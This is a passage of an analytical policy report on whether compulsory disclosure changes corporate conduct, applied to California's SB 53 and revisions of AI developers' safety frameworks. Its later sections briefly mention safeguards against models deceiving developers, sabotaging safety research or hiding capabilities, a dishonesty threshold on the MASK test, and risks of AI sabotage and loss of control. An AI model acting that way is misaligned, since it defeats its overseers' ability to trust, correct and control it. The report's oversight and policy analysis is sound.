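Because factories were randomly assigned to the two groups, which differed only by chance before the experiment began, this is much stronger evidence than most of the research on disclosure. The experiment's main limitation is that the researchers changed several things together, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from taking away the factory's choice of auditor, the central fund, or the repeat measurements. Gujarat's regulator found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment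 of auditors in 2015.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Research on finance helps to separate these changes. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares two agencies that rate how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Both originally charged the investors who read the ratings. Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. Between those years, Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's to the same bonds. Once Standard & Poor's also charged borrowers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Who pays for a rating seems to matter even when nobody re-checks it.

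Inspecting auditors also helps when the audited company still pays them. American law lets the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspect firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including foreign firms, but some foreign governments refused to let the inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go bankrupt, and more often reported serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Governments didn't decide at random whether to admit the inspectors, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

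These studies cast doubt on Illinois's plan to let each AI developer choose and pay its own auditor. The law bars fees that depend on the result, but an auditor could still lose next year's contract over an unfavourable report. The pressure to report favourably may be worse in AI than in Gujarat, because an auditor of frontier developers will have only a handful of possible clients and can't easily replace one that leaves.

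A state could assign auditors itself, rather than let developers choose them, without spending public money. It could pay the auditors from a fee on each developer, much as New York will bill large developers for the cost of its new office. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations know how to audit a frontier developer and some of them may already work for one. But the state could still fix the length of each appointment in advance, so that a developer couldn't dismiss an auditor for a critical report.

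The repeat checks used in Gujarat would be harder to apply to AI developers. There, a second engineer could measure the same chimney and compare the two numbers. An Illinois auditor will have to judge whether a developer "substantially complied" with a framework that the developer wrote. If the framework promises a specific number of testing hours, a second auditor could check that number against the records. If it promises only "appropriate" testing, two honest auditors could disagree, and the state would have no good way to spot a dishonest one.

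## Does compulsory reporting change what firms do?

Factories in Gujarat polluted less once their auditors reported honestly, but the regulator there could shut them down. A pure disclosure law gives nobody that power. Under such a law, firms change what they do only if investors, customers, employees or neighbours read the reports and press them to, or if managers would rather fix a problem than publish it. Accounting researchers call these changes in behaviour "real effects", to distinguish them from changes in the reports themselves.

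### Mine safety in the United States

The clearest evidence comes from a law that required companies to report safety information that was already public. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. It required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to disclose their mines' safety records, including serious violations, proposed fines and deaths, in their annual and quarterly financial reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, most of these companies also had to tell investors within four business days.

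The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, had published the same records on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But few people visited the site, and it often listed a subsidiary as the mine's owner, so investors had to work out which parent company owned each mine.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, used difference-in-differences to measure the effect of the extra publicity. They compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with 23,533 mines whose owners did not, using data from 2002 to 2013. Relative to the comparison mines, inspectors' citations for safety violations fell by 11 percent per hour of inspection, and injuries fell by 13 percent. The injury figure covers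 only those that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week off work, which are hard to hide. The reporting mines averaged about 1.45 of these injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers, so the estimated drop is roughly one injury a year for every 530 workers.

Citations for minor violations also fell, although companies didn't have to report those, and so did injuries. Both drops are evidence against the explanation that citations fell because inspectors went easier on companies that would suffer more from bad publicity.

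Public anger after the disaster is harder to rule out, since it may have frightened publicly traded companies more than private ones. But when Congress tightened the rules for all mines in 2006, after another fatal accident in West Virginia, the two groups responded alike. They had also followed similar trends in the years before Dodd-Frank, and matching mines by size and type barely changed the results.

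The improvement came with lower productivity, as coal mines under the rule produced 7.1 percent less coal per hour of work, relative to the comparison mines. The 0.9 percent fall in productivity given in the paper's abstract is the cost of this as a share of revenue. The researchers assumed that labour costs about 12.5 percent of a coal mine's revenue, and 7.1 percent of 12.5 percent is about 0.9 percent. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the published version also found fewer citations, fewer injuries and lower productivity.

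Companies may have cared about the law because investors reacted to the announcements it required. Before the law, share prices hardly moved in the five days after an inspector issued an imminent-danger order, even though the agency posted the order online. Once companies had to announce these orders themselves, prices fell by an average of 0.7 percent. Mutual funds also sold shares in quarters when a company made such an announcement, especially funds that promise to invest responsibly. This evidence is weaker than the injury data, because the average fall in price was significant only at the 10 percent level and about three-quarters of the companies never made an announcement. Companies may also have cared because senior managers had to sign the financial reports and could no longer plausibly claim ignorance of the violations.

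The mining companies had no control over the facts they published. Federal inspectors visited every underground mine at least four times a year, wrote the citations and could shut a mine. In 2011 the agency imposed more than $152 million in fines. The 13 percent is therefore the effect of publicity on top of direct regulation, and requiring a company to publish its own account of its risks could have a much smaller effect.

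### Profits and pollution in China

China's 2008 rule had no such inspectors. It required companies in two stock market indices, the Shanghai exchange's corporate governance index and the Shenzhen 100, to report on social responsibility, but not to spend anything on it. Chen and colleagues, who found the lower profits described earlier, also compared pollution before and after the rule, from 2006 to 2011. They found that industrial wastewater and sulphur dioxide fell in the cities where the rule had the most impact.

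Company spending on pollution cuts could explain both the lower profits and the cleaner cities. HKUST's *CSR when companies pay and society benefits* (2019) suggests that the reports helped government watchdogs and campaign groups put pressure on companies. City pollution totals also have an advantage over company reports, because a company can't lower its city's total by moving polluting work to a factory in the same city that the rules don't cover.

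The evidence that the rule reduced air pollution is weaker than the evidence that it cost companies money. City totals include the emissions of companies outside the rule, and cities with many large listed companies differ from other cities. China's five-year plan for 2006 to 2010 also set a national target of cutting sulphur dioxide by 10 percent. If officials pushed hardest for cuts in the cities where the covered companies were, the plan could account for some of the fall in emissions.

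### Why studies of the European directive disagree

Researchers disagree about whether the European Union's Non-Financial Reporting Directive, which had mixed effects on the reports themselves, changed what companies do. *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann, 2022) found that companies under the directive increased their social and environmental activities, starting before it took effect in 2017. The increase came mainly from companies that had previously reported little and done little. To check that these companies weren't just improving their image, the researchers also looked at outcomes such as new initiatives, and concluded that the changes were meaningful. *The effects of the EU non-financial reporting directive on corporate social responsibility* (Cuomo, Gaia and colleagues, 2022) covered 2008 to 2018 and also found that companies' social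 responsibility performance improved.

De Villiers, Dumay and colleagues (2025), in *Does mandating corporate social and environmental disclosure improve social and environmental performance?*, found no such improvement. They compared 343 EU companies (358 in the abstract) with 470 American ones, using performance scores from the data company Refinitiv for 2009 to 2013 and 2018 to 2020. They left out the years between, when companies were preparing for the EU's disclosure directive. After adjusting for size, profitability and other characteristics, they found that the European companies' environmental scores had risen by 6.3 points less than the American companies'. The European companies' social scores had risen by 3.2 points more, but that difference could be due to chance.

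The unadjusted averages show a similar pattern:

| Average score | EU, 2013 | EU, 2020 | EU gain | US, 2013 | US, 2020 | US gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 58.4 | 68.4 | 10.0 | 32.0 | 48.6 | 16.6 |
| Social | 58.1 | 74.4 | 16.3 | 44.7 | 58.9 | 14.2 |

De Villiers and colleagues also give these gains as percentages, which makes Europe look worse. Social scores rose by 28 percent in Europe and 32 percent in the United States. The European companies gained more points, but the American companies started from a lower score, so their percentage gain was larger.

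Part of the disagreement comes from which companies each study included. Almost a third of the European companies in Fiechter and colleagues' study were British. De Villiers and colleagues left British companies out, partly because the UK had passed its own Modern Slavery Act in 2015. When they added British companies back, the gain in social scores became significant at the 10 percent level, while the environmental result stayed much the same. They conclude that British law probably explains the earlier finding.

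That conclusion is too strong. Adding companies makes an estimate more precise, so a borderline result can become significant even if the British companies behaved like the others. The Modern Slavery Act also requires large companies to publish a yearly statement on what they do about slavery in their supply chains. If that requirement improved British companies' conduct, the improvement is evidence that compulsory reporting works.

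De Villiers and colleagues also used only companies that Refinitiv had scored in every year from 2009 to 2020. This kept newly added companies from distorting the trend, but Refinitiv probably started with large, well-known companies, many of which had been reporting voluntarily for years. Fiechter and colleagues found the biggest response in companies that had reported little, so a sample with few such companies could miss much of the directive's effect.

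The American comparison group raises another problem. Between 2009 and 2013, environmental scores rose by 6.5 points in Europe and 6.0 in the United States, but American scores then began to rise faster. A reporting law seems unlikely to have made European companies do worse, so the 6.3-point shortfall more likely reflects American companies catching up for other reasons. Some American companies may also have been responding to the directive. Ernst's *Corporate environmental performance under the NFRD* found signs of such spillover beyond the EU.

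The social result is also less negative than it sounds. The 95 percent confidence interval around the 3.2-point gain runs from about −1 to 8 points, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a fairly large one. One study of a single, loosely enforced directive can't support De Villiers and colleagues' claim that disclosure mandates are unlikely to improve practice anywhere in the world.

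The studies also measured different things. Fiechter and colleagues looked largely at activities, and a company can start an energy-saving programme without using much less energy. Refinitiv's scores combine many indicators, drawn from company disclosures, news reports and campaign groups. Fuller reports alone might therefore have raised European scores, which makes the lack of a clear gain stronger evidence against an effect on what firms did.

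Ernst measured greenhouse gas emissions, water use and waste. European companies improved overall, and the effect grew as member states wrote the directive into national law. But companies in energy, materials and utilities, the most polluting industries, did not improve. If nine companies that each emit 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide cut their emissions by 10 percent, while a power company that emits 91,000 tonnes cuts nothing, the average cut per company is 9 percent, but total emissions fall by only 0.9 percent.

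These results conflict less than the papers' abstracts suggest. The directive probably led some companies that had done little to do more, while the heaviest polluters and companies that had long published reports changed much less.

### More giving and more pollution

A reporting duty can also improve one kind of conduct at the expense of another. During a national campaign against poverty, China required some listed companies to report their contributions to it. Jiang, Kang and Liang (2024), in *The Externalities of ESG Disclosure*, compared these companies with others that did not have to report. The companies that had to report gave more to poverty relief, but they also polluted more.

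Pollution rose most at companies that were short of money or faced strong competition, which suggests that donations and pollution control were funded from the same budget. A company with $10 million to spend on both might move $2 million from pollution control to a village school that officials will notice, and then run its waste-treatment plant less often. It would report the school as a success even though families downstream would get dirtier water.

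Jiang, Kang and colleagues report in *The Externalities of Mandatory ESG Disclosure* that pollution rose after the government singled out poverty relief, even though the companies already had to report on general environmental and social matters. This doesn't contradict the fall in pollution that followed the 2008 rule, which covered social responsibility in general. But a researcher who measured only the subject of a new requirement could mistake a shift in spending for an overall improvement.

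Publishing a measurement can also change how people make it. Christensen and colleagues cite research by Jin and Leslie on restaurants that had to display hygiene grades. Once customers could see the grades, inspectors became more likely to award scores just above the cut-off for a higher grade. The restaurants did become cleaner, but perhaps by less than the grades suggested.

### Three conditions for changing conduct

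In their research review, Christensen, Hail and Leuz give three conditions for reporting to change what firms do. The standards must be specific and enforced, the duty to report must apply to bad performers who would otherwise stay silent, and the people who use the information must be able to understand it and act on it.

The American mining rule had much more specific standards than the European directive. A mine owner had to list every serious citation, however small its effect on the company's finances. A European company could choose its own reporting framework, and only nine member states' laws mentioned an outside check. European penalties were also weak. Italy's fines for leaving out relevant information ran from €20,000 to €150,000, and the maximum for a responsible individual in Bulgaria was about €1,500. University of Auckland's *Without sanctions, sustainability disclosures lack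 impact* (2024) gives the lack of meaningful sanctions as a possible reason European companies didn't improve. This is plausible, but the companies that Fiechter and colleagues studied did respond to the same directive, so weak penalties may limit how many companies change without preventing all of them from changing.

The condition about bad performers fits the finding that European companies with little previous reporting or activity responded most. A law requiring companies to publish injury figures changes little for those that already do, but a company that has kept its figures private must either accept the embarrassment or reduce its injuries.

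Disclosure often falls short because the people who use it cannot easily act on it. Restaurant hygiene grades work well because a diner can read one letter in the window and walk to the restaurant next door. Investors could act on the mining announcements by selling their shares. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant may understand its emissions report but be unable to afford to move, and can benefit only if a campaign group or an official puts pressure on the plant.

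Christensen, Hail and Leuz argue that direct regulation suits airline safety better than disclosure does. Few passengers could understand a maintenance report, and crashes are too rare for an airline's record to help them much. Suppose one airline has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash on each flight and another has five times that risk. If each makes 50,000 flights a year, the safer airline has about a 95 percent chance of a year without a crash, and the more dangerous one has about a 78 percent chance. In most years, neither would crash, and passengers couldn't tell them apart by their records. Crashes also endanger people on the ground, who can't protect themselves by choosing a different airline. A regulator can set maintenance standards, inspect planes and ground a dangerous one before it crashes.

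## How have AI developers' safety frameworks and model reports changed?

Most companies covered by SB 53 already published safety frameworks and model reports before it took effect in January 2026, so counting documents would show little about the law's effect. Any effect is more likely to appear in their content, especially in which promises the companies added, kept or weakened once the state could fine them for breaking one.

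### What companies disclosed voluntarily

The longest record comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led group of academic researchers launched in 2023. (A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that other products build on.) The index scores companies out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclose about their flagship model, from training data sources to risk test results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the method and scores have changed over three editions.

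| Edition | Companies | Average score | Range | How the researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 to 54 | Searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 to 85 | Asked companies to submit reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14 to 95 | Used reports from seven companies and searched for information on the other six |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the researchers inviting companies to write reports for the index, which kept the same 100 indicators. Although the index is an academic ranking with no legal force, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of this information was easy to reveal, such as that a company had used no human labour to create its training data.

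The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers replaced many of the indicators. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI got 14 points. Most companies from the 2024 edition also scored lower. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. But Anthropic and Mistral were among the six companies whose information the researchers had to gather themselves, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy used to train its 2024 model but published neither for its 2025 model.

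The five largest American developers in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. This is a problem for the theory that companies will disclose what they know even without a law. IBM scored 95, so near-complete disclosure was possible, yet customers did not punish IBM's rivals enough to make them follow. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy.

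Most of the index is unrelated to catastrophic risk. Companies earn points for disclosing the water used in training, the pay of data workers and the five biggest government contracts. SB 53 does not require any of these disclosures, so a company could comply fully with the law and still score badly.

The nonprofit SaferAI provided a closer baseline when it assessed twelve developers' frameworks just before the law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion.

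| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The percentages are low partly because of the benchmark, which three of the same researchers had helped to write. AI developers are still arguing about how to measure risk, whereas nuclear operators have had decades to work out how much is acceptable. The right-hand column is a fairer standard, since at least one developer had already made each of those commitments. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without any scientific advance. For example, the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, though a company could appoint one.

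Stelling and colleagues also found that the frameworks left companies a lot of discretion. No company scored above 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how they would measure them. The frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" when describing the most important decisions, including whether to pause development. This matters for the theory that promises become vaguer when they are enforceable, because these promises were already vague when companies risked only embarrassment by breaking them.

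Developers were also unreliable about publishing model reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later. SB 53 makes Google's and OpenAI's explanations harder to rely on, because its duty to publish depends on the computing power used to train a model and on whether others can use the model.

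### The frameworks after SB 53

The most detailed comparison of old and new frameworks is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which tracked individual commitments through every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Zhu ignored rewording and renumbering, and counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who was involved, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what would happen as a result.

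| Developer and revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI, December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

These counts are approximate. Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's own model, to do a first round of coding and to check that coding's reliability, and no other person coded the commitments independently. A commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another counts as weakened. The table also gives a minor commitment the same weight as a promise not to release a dangerous model.

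Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, becoming the first major developer to set out how it planned to comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control over them. It also describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic described much of the framework as an evolution of existing practice, so the content was largely a restatement. The important change was that Anthropic now had one document for legal compliance and another, its older Responsible Scaling Policy, that would remain a voluntary statement of what the company considers best practice.

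xAI replaced its Risk Management Framework with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on December 30, two days before the law took effect. Eight of the nine material changes added or strengthened a commitment. Six months later xAI revised the document again, and this time most of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. The December version had set a numerical limit for releasing a model, which was that it must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The June version replaced this with a general statement that xAI applies acceptance criteria to each "systemic risk". Allowing a model to lie 49 percent of the time was hardly strict, but outsiders could check it. "Systemic risk" is the European AI Act's term, so xAI may have had the European rules in mind more than California's.

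Google's biggest recent weakening of its safety framework came a week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. The framework had defined one danger level as AI speeding up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. In September 2025, Google changed this to substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Someone could have tried to work out whether research had doubled in speed, but the new definition specifies neither a baseline rate nor an amount of acceleration, so nobody can tell when it has been met. Google's next revision, in April 2026, strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

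Meta's April 2026 revision added far more than any other. It also changed the measure for models that tests suggest pose a high risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", provided there is strong evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. Meta included this change in its list of revisions. It had been less open in March 2025, when it replaced the file of its first framework without giving it a new version number. The original covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones available, while the replacement covered only models that exceed them.

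Among the versions Zhu collected up to July 2026, the latest revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, before the law passed. The changes Zhu counted at OpenAI therefore can't be reactions to a law already in force. The April 2025 revision replaced a commitment to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing with a clause that leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. In May 2026 the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which Zhu did not compare with the earlier document.

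Among developers with more than one version of their safety framework, including Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver, 78 percent of material changes to existing commitments before 2026 weakened, removed or relocated them, compared with 72 percent from January 2026. New commitments grew from 27 percent of all material changes (52 of 196) to 43 percent (121 of 283). This is roughly what one would expect from a law that lists subjects for companies to cover but sets no standards for those subjects. However, most of the growth came from Meta, and the later figure is 32 percent without it.

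Microsoft provides the clearest case of a legal minimum replacing a stricter promise. It had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, but its February 2026 version changed this to at least every twelve. Microsoft said the change was "to align with regulatory obligations". Both SB 53 and the European Code of Practice call for a review at least once a year. Some companies did the same under the European sustainability directive when they stopped publishing indicators that they didn't consider relevant to it. Discussing improvements less often does little harm, but a company could use the same reasoning to weaken a more important safeguard.

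Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* calls what the law produces "disclosure of intentions". The description fits the frameworks better than the model reports, which also have to summarise test results. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI, each gave the evaluation group METR access to their most capable internal models, which allowed some outside checking of what the companies actually do. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), this led to the first assessment comparing several companies' risks from models used internally. SB 53 doesn't require this access. Companies in other industries also sought more outside assurance once reporting became compulsory, although the AI developers may have had other reasons.

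### Changes that companies don't announce

SB 53 requires developers to justify a material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days, but not to list what changed, so an explanation can be vague even about an important change. When Google removed the "2x" from its danger level in September 2025, before the law applied, it told readers it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu measured how common such vague explanations are by asking whether someone who read only the company's explanation of a revision would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction.

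For 64 percent of material changes, the explanation didn't make clear what had happened to the commitment. In about half of these cases, it mentioned the general subject, such as safeguards or governance. In the rest, which made up 30 percent of all material changes, it didn't mention even the subject.

The justification requirement did not visibly help. Readers couldn't clearly identify 60 percent of the changes in the three revisions before 2026 that came with an explanation, and 67 percent in the five afterwards. With so few revisions, that rise could easily be due to the particular companies involved. Three of the later five were the first from Meta, Microsoft and Naver with an explanation for Zhu to examine.

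Companies also seemed less likely to say that they had weakened a commitment than that they had strengthened one. Readers couldn't clearly identify 70 percent of the weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of the strengthened ones. But if a mention of the general subject is enough, the figures are 33 and 30 percent, and the difference could be due to chance. Companies may therefore not have been hiding the subjects on which they had weakened their commitments.

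xAI published no explanation that Zhu could find for any of its revisions. For the first three, it had no legal duty to. The June 2026 revision is different because SB 53 was by then in force and Zhu finished collecting documents more than 30 days later. If xAI is a large frontier developer, if the revision was material in the law's sense and if the company really published no justification, it broke one of the law's simplest rules. Zhu does not make this accusation, and the statute doesn't define a material modification. Still, this would be a much easier breach to prove than a failure to run "appropriate" tests.

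Anthropic discloses more than the law requires but still leaves gaps. For five of the eight revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy that Zhu lists, the company published a redline, a copy with every change marked. It also publishes a list of changes to its compliance framework, but by the time Zhu looked, it had removed the three earlier versions from the website that hosts the framework, so readers couldn't check the list against them. In an entry from June 2026, for example, the company says it "revised" its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but readers can't tell whether the change makes Anthropic act earlier or later than before.

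### Did the law make Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

On February 24, 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic weakened a well-known promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The previous version said that Anthropic would pause training until stronger security was in place if a model became capable enough to require it. In the new version, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a significant lead over its competitors.

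The timing fits the theory that companies weaken promises once breaking them becomes illegal. Keeping a promise to stop training could cost a developer far more than a $1 million fine, and a court might order the developer to keep it. Anthropic gave a different reason. It said it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and that the whole industry would have to deal with some of the risks together. On this view, a pause by one company would do little good if its competitors carried on.

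Anthropic's reason is more convincing because the company began to weaken its promises to pause in 2024, when no law in force could explain the change. Its first policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause whenever its ability to train models outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In October 2024, almost a year before Newsom signed SB 53, it replaced this commitment with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and allowed two executives to approve temporary measures instead. Zhu found no mention of that change in the company's list of revisions. Other promises to pause remained until 2026.

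California also probably could not hold Anthropic to its voluntary policy, because Anthropic had said in December that a separate compliance framework would serve for SB 53. Anthropic therefore had less legal reason to weaken the voluntary policy. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to that policy, but openly announcing a change to it is hardly misleading.

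A less famous change in the same revision is better evidence for the theory. The old policy described in some detail how Anthropic planned to audit its security, including independent checks on its assessment of threats, sample tests of its controls and attacks by well-known experts. Zhu traced these commitments to the compliance framework, which says that the company's controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed". The state can enforce the framework, but its wording is much less specific than the old policy's. The framework is also a more general document written for several regulators, so it may be vague for reasons other than legal caution.

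When it published that framework, Anthropic argued that laws like SB 53 ensure that companies' safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". It gave a long explanation when it abandoned the pause commitment, but a reader of that explanation could not clearly identify 58 of the revision's 86 material changes. Publicity makes it harder to drop a famous promise unnoticed, but few people would have noticed the absence of the security audits.

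### The first allegation of a breach

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity, meaning it might help someone do serious damage through cyberattacks. A few days later, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI violated the California law's requirement that developers comply with their own frameworks. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

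Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that OpenAI was also withholding full access from software developers, which would have let them automate the model on a large scale, and limiting riskier cybersecurity work to vetted professionals. These measures guard against misuse by people, not the misbehaviour by the model itself that the disputed safeguards address.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework requires the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card.

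One dispute is over what OpenAI's framework means. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI should have changed the framework before the release if it didn't intend to follow it. SB 53 would have allowed that, as long as OpenAI published the new version and a justification. OpenAI instead explained the clause in the system card, so readers learned of its narrower interpretation only when the model was coming out.

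Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, there is a second dispute over whether the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure this and relies on indirect tests. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the world on measures of completing tasks independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute from the system card, because the answer depends partly on the judgement of OpenAI's experts.

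California's Attorney General would bring any case, but the office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The question came up again in July, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same kind of safeguards for models it used internally at scale. By then, OpenAI had had five months to remove an ambiguity it had acknowledged.

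This case partly supports both sides of the argument about SB 53. The Midas Project could not have compared the framework with the system card if both had not been published, and without the law a mismatch would have been only an embarrassment. But the problem was found by an advocacy group rather than the state. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this, noting that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because a company can write whatever plan it likes and change it when needed.

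The outcome could affect how companies write their next frameworks. Every developer has a reason to keep its clauses ambiguous if ambiguity is a good defence, but a clear promise becomes safer than a vague one if the Attorney General treats ambiguity as the company's own fault. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how detailed the frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover among the choices California faces in carrying it out.

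Europe's regulator has more power but works less publicly. Even before the European Commission gained the power to fine companies in August 2026, those that had signed the Code of Practice were supposed to send its AI Office each framework update within five business days and explain how and why the framework had changed. The office could compare the versions itself rather than wait for a watchdog to notice a difference. If it persuaded a company to restore a weakened promise, the public might see only the new text.

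### Why before and after cannot settle the cause

Comparing developers' frameworks from 2025 and 2026 is not a reliable way to measure SB 53's effect, because the companies helped to shape what the law requires. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. Such a law could fully preserve those practices without visibly changing the documents. Its benefit would appear only if a company later wanted to stop publishing and the law deterred it.

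Some changes also came before the law took effect. xAI's December 2025 revision has a title close to the term used in the California statute. Counting it as evidence of what xAI did without a legal duty would understate the law's effect. Google's September revision is harder to classify, because the company knew that a law might be coming and was also subject to new European duties.

Other pressures on developers changed over the same months. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government that opposed state regulation of AI while growing model capabilities were drawing new attention to the risks. Federal opposition might encourage companies to promise less, while attention to the risks might encourage them to promise more. Competition probably mattered too, since Anthropic's new pause clause explicitly depends on how close its rivals are.

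A better study would begin by comparing developers covered by the law with developers outside it. Among the companies with more than one framework version in Zhu's collection, only Naver is likely to be outside the law, because it has probably never trained a model large enough to be covered. When Naver revised its framework in July 2026, it weakened or removed 11 of the 15 existing commitments it materially changed, or 73 percent. For Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI together, the figure since January is 97 of 134, or 72 percent. The similar rates suggest that the law didn't push the covered companies toward stronger or weaker commitments, but one company is too few to form a proper comparison group. Naver's earlier framework is also available in English only as a summary, which makes the comparison less reliable.

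The study should also compare disclosures the law requires with those it doesn't. The Transparency Index already has indicators for both. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their risk thresholds, their use of outside evaluators and their protection against model theft, but not to disclose how much they pay data workers or how far their training data overlaps with the questions used to test the model. Both kinds of disclosure should improve if a company has simply become more open, but the required kind should improve more if the law is responsible.

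Suppose researchers score how specific each disclosure is, from 0 to 100, and get these averages before and after the law:

| Developers | Information the law requires | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the law | 40 → 60 | 30 → 38 |
| Not covered | 30 → 36 | 20 → 24 |

Among the covered developers, required information improved by 20 points and other information by 8, a difference of 12. Developers outside the law had no duty to improve either kind, but their required information still improved by 2 points more than the rest, perhaps because everyone had become more interested in catastrophic risk. Subtracting this gives an estimate of the law's effect:

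(20 − 8) − (6 − 4) = 12 − 2 = 10 points

Economists call this a triple difference. It removes the effects of a general rise in openness at the covered companies and of a rise in interest in catastrophic risk that affects all companies equally. The estimate would still be too high if the law led companies to neglect what it doesn't mention, as some Chinese companies cut back on pollution control when they had to report on poverty relief. If the covered developers moved staff from other disclosures to the required ones, and the score for other information stayed at 30, the estimate would rise to (20 − 0) − 2 = 18 points. The law would look almost twice as effective, even though the required information had improved by the same 20 points. Researchers should therefore publish all four changes as well as the final estimate.

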